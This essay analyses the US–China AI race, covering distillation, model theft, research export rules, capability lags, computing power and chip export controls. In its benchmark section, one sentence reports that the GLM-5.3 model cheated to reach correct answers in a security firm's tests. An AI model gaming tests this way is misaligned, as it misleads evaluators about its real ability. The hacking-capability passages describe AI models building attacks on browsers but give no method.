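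In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on chips. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved the companies' models.

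OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek replied in the journal *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not have copied o1's raw reasoning from OpenAI's service, because OpenAI hid that reasoning from customers. A seller can slow distillation by hiding a model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts, but it still has to show customers the answers they pay for, and they can use those answers to train another model.

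### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) gives away the finished product and can't take it back. In 2024, according to Reuters, researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could do little to enforce it. The researchers added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, far too few to train such a model from scratch, so Meta had in effect paid for most of the tool's development.

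Weights reveal much less about how to make the next model. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its method, but kept its training data and code private. Within days, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing parts.

American companies also benefit from Chinese releases. In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics the Chinese government censors.

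### Theft

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he copied internal documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China, and a colleague scanned his badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

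Ding's files could have saved a competitor years of design work, but the competitor would still have needed a factory able to make the chips. A hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 got less, taking details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but not reaching the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to the New York Times. Neither theft is reported to have included the weights of a frontier model. There has probably been more theft than is publicly known, since successful thieves leave few traces. The American government, for example, took years to discover the Soviet atomic spies.

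### American law on exporting science

American officials and scientists had been arguing about controls on research since the Defense Science Board's 1976 report, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, 1985). In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology, but that universities and open science were a minor source.

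In September 1985, the Reagan administration adopted the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189, which still applies. Under this directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial design and production. If national security requires control, an agency should classify the work, and should decide this before awarding the grant. The directive also warned that leakage from universities could become a bigger problem as they worked more closely with industry.

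The Commerce Department's export rules apply the same idea. *Part 734*, issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempts nearly all unclassified technology that is already public. Section 734.8, the "fundamental research exclusion", also exempts technology from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. They lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons, though a sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent.

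Where no exemption applies, a conversation can count as an export. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, US rules treat this as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

The government regulates how AI companies share their secrets but mostly lets them decide what to keep secret. If a company keeps a training method secret, the method falls under the export rules, and the company may need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee. The company needs no licence to post the same method on the internet, even though anyone in China can then read it.

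In January 2021, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) to protect government-funded research from foreign interference. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes how the memorandum weakened the assumption that openness is a strength. Researchers must disclose their foreign funding, and universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run security programmes that cover hacking, foreign travel and export controls. Five years later, agencies had still not put into effect the requirement that universities certify these programmes, according to the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

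Since then the government has moved from requiring disclosure to banning work with particular institutions. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a Pentagon blacklist. In January 2026 the Pentagon prohibited collaboration with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. In July the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had weighed risks case by case, announced a full ban on funded work with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, 2026). By August the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to its blacklist, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026).

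The Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). In October the Pentagon announced that its audits had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese institutions.

A proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would go further. It would bar scientists from spending grant money on any collaboration with foreign adversaries and several other groups of countries, including those under security-related restrictions, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it (Zhang 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, thinks the security-related group could include even European allies, because the United States restricted chip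 exports to 17 EU countries in early 2025. American scientists could have to leave an international project if it had a single Chinese member.

The advocacy group Stand Up for Science argues that the proposal would also disqualify grant-funded research from the fundamental research exclusion. This is plausible, since LBNL, a national laboratory in California, warns its researchers that a project loses the exclusion if it accepts citizenship restrictions on who may join the team. American laboratories might then need licences to discuss some of their unpublished work with their foreign students.

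Congress has blocked the proposed OMB grants rule until 11 December 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biologists' association, notes that the NSF dropped the provisions of its draft policy that were based only on the proposal, while other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal.

### Whether openness helps the leader or its rivals

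People who favour openness argue that the leader learns from foreigners too. In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, says that Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and measuring bulk quantum materials, and that losing direct contact with them would harm his work. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in this view, but Kivelson is describing his own field. In the same article, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warns that losing contact would also leave the United States knowing less about what China can do.

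Similarly, in AI, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek published in February 2024 is now a standard tool, and Hugging Face has included it in its free training software.

Restrictions can also drive away people who would have stayed. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

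The contrary argument is that American taxpayers are paying for research that helps China's military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made this argument in a press release welcoming the Pentagon's audits (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Mayer Brown describes one of the cases Congress has raised, that of a Stanford professor who also held a post at a research centre under China's nuclear weapons laboratory. The professor had published about 58 co-authored papers that acknowledged support from the American Department of Energy, 31 of them with the Chinese centre, which is on an American trade blacklist.

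The counts of 80 cancelled collaborations and 31 papers show that restricted institutions had access to American scientists, but not what those institutions learned or whether it improved a weapon. The Corson panel tried to compare the routes by which technology leaked, but it studied the Soviet Union, which had far fewer scientists at American universities than China has now.

What a country gains from open exchange depends partly on how much others know that it doesn't. Google probably had little to learn from China about language models in 2017, but Kivelson has a good deal to learn from China about quantum materials today. The case for openness therefore gets stronger as a rival catches up, which is also when politicians are most likely to want restrictions.

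For frontier AI, the new rules mostly target the wrong institutions. The transformer, o1, Llama, the distilled versions of Claude and the files Ding stole all came from companies, which pay for most of this work themselves. Rules on university grants would have stopped none of these, though they might protect other fields and could slow the training of future AI researchers in China.

### Two discoveries made by AI

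Publication could matter more if AI does much of the research, because a leader might then have far more results to give away. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how this works.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this limit for every c, and it published its paper and a computer-checkable proof (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Anthropic posted its own refutation of the hypothesis the next day.

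Natalya Samoilova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that the two companies reached the result independently. Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If either company had kept its result secret, the world would have had the other's within days. Both drew on decades of open research (Anthropic's paper lists 92 references). But both are American companies with some of the world's best models, so the case is evidence that two leaders can reach the same result at about the same time, and only weak evidence about a follower with worse models and fewer chips.

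Outsiders quickly caught up with the finished result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. These researchers had a great advantage over the original models because they knew the hypothesis was false and could read a proof.

A government that had kept this algorithm secret would have gained almost nothing, because the algorithm doesn't make any real problem easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result did change what computer scientists believe about hard problems.

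The attack on HAWK would have been much more valuable to hide. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. This took 60 hours and about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

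Halving the strength of a key cuts the attacker's work by much more than half. If forging a signature once took 2^128 steps, for example, it would now take about 2^64, which may be within a government's means. An intelligence agency that had found the attack could have kept quiet, waited for other countries to adopt HAWK, and then forged software updates. It would have been betting that, for several years, nobody else would spend $100,000 on the same problem. If its own country had adopted HAWK too, a rival that found the attack could have used it against that country.

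### If laboratories kept their results secret

Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect governments to hide discoveries of this kind. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they argue that the absence of public breakthroughs should not reassure anyone. They also think that advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power. In their example, half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising new idea about breaking codes per million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI's idea would be worth testing even if it were a million times less likely to work.

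The Navier–Stokes proof and the attack on HAWK both cost far more than a few hundred dollars, so the example understates the cost of solving hard problems. But both were well within the budget of a government or large company. The method also works only where answers are easy to check, as with a proof or a broken code, whereas someone still has to build a new jet engine to test it.

Publishing a result gives away much less than publishing the means of producing it. Someone who reads Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT gets the algorithm and the proof, but not the internal model that found them or the computers it ran on. The reader can't use the paper to refute the next hypothesis. In human science, by contrast, people who read a paper can often do similar work themselves.

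Published results do give followers some of the ability that produced them. A follower learns which problems AI can now solve, as DeepSeek learned from o1, and can use published proofs to train its own models. Results about AI itself help followers the most. If an AI discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, anyone with enough chips who read the paper could build better models and use them to look for further improvements. A leader that wanted to stay ahead could therefore publish most of its mathematics and keep its training methods secret, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

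Wider secrecy would slow followers more, but it would also hurt the leader, because outsiders would not simplify its proofs or find its mistakes, and its own companies would repeat one another's work. Secrecy would not prevent independent discovery, which took the two American companies less than two weeks in the case of 3-SAT. It would make a lead harder to judge from outside, because other countries would see only the models and results the leader chose to release.

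## Measurements: how far behind the followers are

In late 2026, the best released Chinese models were about three months behind the best released American ones on general tests and about half a year behind in hacking. The gap in computing power was much larger.

### How to compute a lag

A lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a score and a follower matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated lags for open-weight models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

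By 3 December no open-weight model had done better than Kimi, whose lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, so the same model can be correctly described as two months behind and, a month later, as three. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the open-weight lag as a rough proxy for China's.

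A lag does not measure how far the leader has moved since it passed the follower's level. Five days after Moonshot released Kimi's weights, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. That release did not change Kimi's lag, which depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. Moonshot might need much more or much less than three months to reach 368.

### General ability and hacking

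Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the longest tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, with length measured by how long the tasks take people, and finds a lag of 4.4 months.

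Followers are further behind in some specific skills. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and it scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

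For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

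CAISI, the American government's testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

AISI warned that followers might not keep up with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026 that were far better at hacking than their predecessors. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Mythos Preview, only five months earlier, so Zhipu had quickly matched at least part of the American models' improvement.

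The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages. According to Futurism, Stanford University's annual AI report found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers the same report. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so a small difference in votes could hide a large difference on hard problems.

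Some estimates are higher. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American companies were six to nine months ahead.

### Whether the gap has changed since 2024

Two analyses give nearly opposite accounts of how far open models lagged in the winter of 2024–25. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. They used different tests, but both could be right, because one release can cut the lag by months. Raschka put R1 130 days behind, the time between OpenAI's preview of o1 and R1's release.

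The longer series do not move in one direction:

| Series | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability at release (Raschka) | 71 days (Llama 3.1, 2024); 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, mid-2026); 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| General ability (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, mid-2026) |
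| Hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

AISI's figures are good evidence that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But such rates rarely hold for long, and a follower that partly copies the leader should slow as it runs out of things to copy.

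Still, the leaders improved enormously over these two years, and the followers roughly kept pace.

### Scores that make a follower look better

On nine public tests, the LessWrong post found a lag of four to six months. On eight private tests, whose questions developers can't see, the lag was eight to ten months. The most likely reason is that followers train more heavily on public tests or very similar questions. Leaders can do this too, so the difference between the two lags would reflect only how much more followers do it. The private tests may also happen to cover skills in which followers are weaker.

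Developers also choose which results to advertise. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for its earlier model Kimi K3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. Artificial Analysis, which chose its own tests, ranked Kimi K3 below Sol. A model may also find a correct answer in a way the testers did not intend. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 did this in tests by the security company Irregular.

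Distillation also raises scores, though the resulting ability may be real. If a follower relies on distillation, its lag measures how quickly it can copy a model already on sale, and it might fall further behind if the leader stopped selling. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

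Some errors have the opposite effect. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated how well open-weight models perform, because it did not look for the best settings for each one.

### Unreleased models

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January, uses it privately for five months and releases it on 1 June. A follower finishes an equally good model on 1 August and releases it on 1 September. The public lag is three months, from June to September, but the follower finished its model seven months after the leader did. In general,

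private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

which in this case is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months. If the follower had also waited five months, both lags would be the same. If it had waited longer than the leader, the public lag would exaggerate how far behind it was.

Few outsiders know how long these delays are, but some American ones have been long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and the models that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026 were internal ones. OpenAI cancelled one release, according to Parrack's (2026) essay for Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Chinese companies that give their weights away probably wait less, since they need users to adopt a model before a better one appears. If so, the private lag is longer than the public one, perhaps by several months.

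Followers can't distil a model that nobody sells, so they would find it harder to close the private part of the gap, though they could still steal the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as a foreign state could take most of it overnight by stealing models, and says American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

### Computing power

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That is a ratio of about seven to one, while Parrack puts it at nine to one. The ratio may be growing, because the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data.

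China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated these shares mainly from customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records could miss smuggled chips and chips made entirely in China, so China's true share may be somewhat higher.

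The American lead in computing power is also much longer than the American lead in models. The amount of AI computing power added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years. Parrack argues that this lead matters more than the lead of a few months in models.

A country's total computing power does not determine how good its best model is, because many companies share the chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If the Chinese government pooled most of the country's chips, it could give a single project about as much computing power as OpenAI had. Parrack estimates that, without pooling, a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much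 computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Its research might be only 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up a project in proportion. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres, including unfinished ones, are in China.

Computing power matters more directly for running models. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. Parrack adds that if China used half its computing power for research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If three American companies each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much.

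More computing power can also get better work out of the same model. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it produce five times as much text while working, it could handle 10.5-hour tasks. Lyptus found that the length of task models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so the extra computing was worth about ten months of progress. Lyptus also estimated that open models were only 5.7 months behind. A country short of chips could still run its models this way on the few tasks it cares about most.

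Chinese models are cheaper to use, which offsets some of the shortage. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got equally far. Prices are an imperfect guide to the computing power a model needs, because companies can sell at a loss.

### Use in industry and the armed forces

For much everyday work, a model from six months ago is good enough. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

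Chinese models have spread quickly for this reason. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* reports that Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent during 2025. These figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. They leave out the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they don't support the Council's description of them as shares of global AI use.

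*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Luong describes a loop in which wide use improves the models, and better models attract more users. This is the same process as Sytsma's deployment flywheel, but here it benefits the follower.

China may be ahead in using AI in factories. It installs more industrial robots than the United States, as Rogelberg notes, though many robots use little AI. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a survey whose results were very favourable to Chinese AI in the physical world. Armed forces disclose too little about their use of AI for outsiders to make a similar comparison. A lag in models is also weak evidence about military use, since a military may need years to approve software that a company can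 adopt in a week.

### What a gap in months says about dominance

The lags are fairly good evidence of whether a lead in released models lasts. Most estimates since 2024 have fallen between two and ten months, far shorter than the American atomic monopoly. But if AI made research much faster, a lead of a few months could be worth much more than it is now.

In that case the public lag might also be one of the last numbers to change. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker ones, so the released models could stay three months apart while the private gap grew to years. A sudden increase in one country's share of computing power might give an earlier warning, because large data centres are hard to hide, but a software breakthrough that needed no new chips would not cause such an increase.

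The lags are weaker evidence about usable power. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind in hacking when Epoch AI's researchers tested it against Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. It used security fixes that had not yet reached those users to build successful attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. A follower can do serious damage without matching the leader, so a leader that wanted to dominate it would need a better model, defences against the follower's AI, and a way to deal with nuclear weapons that work without AI.

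## Trade restrictions: shared suppliers and attempts to withhold chips and models

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but it relied on other countries to build that lead. American companies design most of the world's AI chips. A Taiwanese company manufactures them on Dutch machines with German mirrors, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. No country can make these chips by itself, but the countries that carry out the essential steps can together keep them from a rival. Washington has tried to keep them from China in this way since October 2022. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also barred foreigners from using two American AI models.

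### How an advanced AI chip is made

| Step | Main suppliers | Country | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States | Empyrean, with a narrower range of tools |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | SMEE, for older kinds of chip |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss | Germany | None of comparable quality |
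| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Several less advanced companies |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Shin-Etsu and others | Japan | Several companies, mostly for older chips |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | Many companies | China | Not needed |

Nvidia's engineers use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. In May 2025 the US government cut off sales of this software to China. It allowed sales again about five weeks later, under a deal in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earths.

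A factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon with light, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and ASML is the only company that makes machines that print with it. Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors, which Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML builds the light source in San Diego, which gives the American government some legal control over a Dutch product. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

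SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. According to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

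Fabrication depends on skill as well as machines, because a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is e^(−A·d), where A is the chip's area and d is the number of defects per unit area. Huawei's main processor in 2025 joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 successor uses two of about 400. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. Huawei probably accepted smaller pieces to reduce the share it had to discard.

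A processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks next to the processor. In packaging, the last step of production, a manufacturer mounts both on a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processors and eight stacks of memory this way.

### What the shared suppliers mean for a leader

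The United States would struggle if it lost access to chips made in Taiwan. The world's AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so most of it is less than a year old. A leader that got no new chips for a year would end the year with about 40 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Its existing chips would keep working, so a follower that lost the same supplier would not catch up immediately.

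The US government is trying to reduce this risk by moving production to the United States. Under an agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies that build chip factories there can import a certain quantity of chips without paying new tariffs, according to *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but those factories still need the Dutch machines and Korean memory.

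The same dependence lets a coalition deny chips to an outsider. The United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and nearly every advanced chip is made with it. TSMC therefore needs American permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers, even at its factories in Taiwan. To restrict lithography machines, the United States also needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which tightened their own export rules in 2023.

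Export controls hurt some coalition members more than others. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China, mostly of older machines that were still legal to export. Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s exposed the same problem, though ASML's sales, unlike Toshiba's, were open and licensed.

These suppliers make it unlikely that the United States could gain a decisive lead against its allies' wishes. A Dutch or Korean refusal to supply the United States would hurt it as badly as such refusals have hurt China. Neither country has threatened this, probably because American companies are among the suppliers' best customers and both countries rely on American military protection.

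### China's hold over minerals

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Missiles, electric cars and chipmaking machines all contain rare-earth magnets.

In April 2025 China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including two needed to make the strongest magnets. This disrupted factories abroad within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October China added five more metals to the list and claimed authority over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

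China won a concession on export controls with this threat. In September 2025 the United States had expanded its trade blacklist to include companies at least half owned by those already on it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the blacklist expansion until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formally extended their truce on that day. China's suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, but its licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force.

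China has also suspended until 27 January 2027 its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in some chips and military equipment. China still bars exports to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

In Sytsma's simulation, a follower tried to slow the leader by restricting its access to hardware. China could come closest to doing this by restricting minerals, but its hold over them may not last as long as ASML's over lithography. Many countries have deposits, and refining is dirty and low-profit but doesn't depend on secret methods. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new sources and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent in roughly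 a decade. Countries can also stockpile metals without them becoming obsolete, whereas a stockpile of chips loses value every year. China's leverage is therefore greatest in the first months of a dispute.

### What the United States barred

A US rule of 7 October 2022 restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and the equipment used to make the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes how the government tightened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

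Nvidia kept designing chips that it could legally sell to China. The first US rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast data transfer between chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of one such version, the H800. The 2023 revision barred the modified chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but plenty of memory. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025.

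In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei had already been stockpiling it. Huawei had obtained TSMC processors too, and an examination of its leading 2025 chip found TSMC processors and Korean memory.

### The H200 reversal

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had legally sold there since 2022, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would now review applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. An American laboratory had to test each shipment, and total sales to China could not exceed half of sales for use in the United States.

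The rule applied only to chips leaving the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they had to pass through the United States first, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued that abandoning the Chinese market would hurt the United States. Janet Egan and James Sanders, in work summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), answered that selling the chips to China threatened a key American advantage. The institute IST agreed that the chips would help Chinese companies train better models in the short term. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it doubted that they would keep China dependent on American chips, because China was not slowing its efforts to replace them.

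In practice, few H200 chips reached China, partly because Beijing didn't want them. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, China let the first ones in, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

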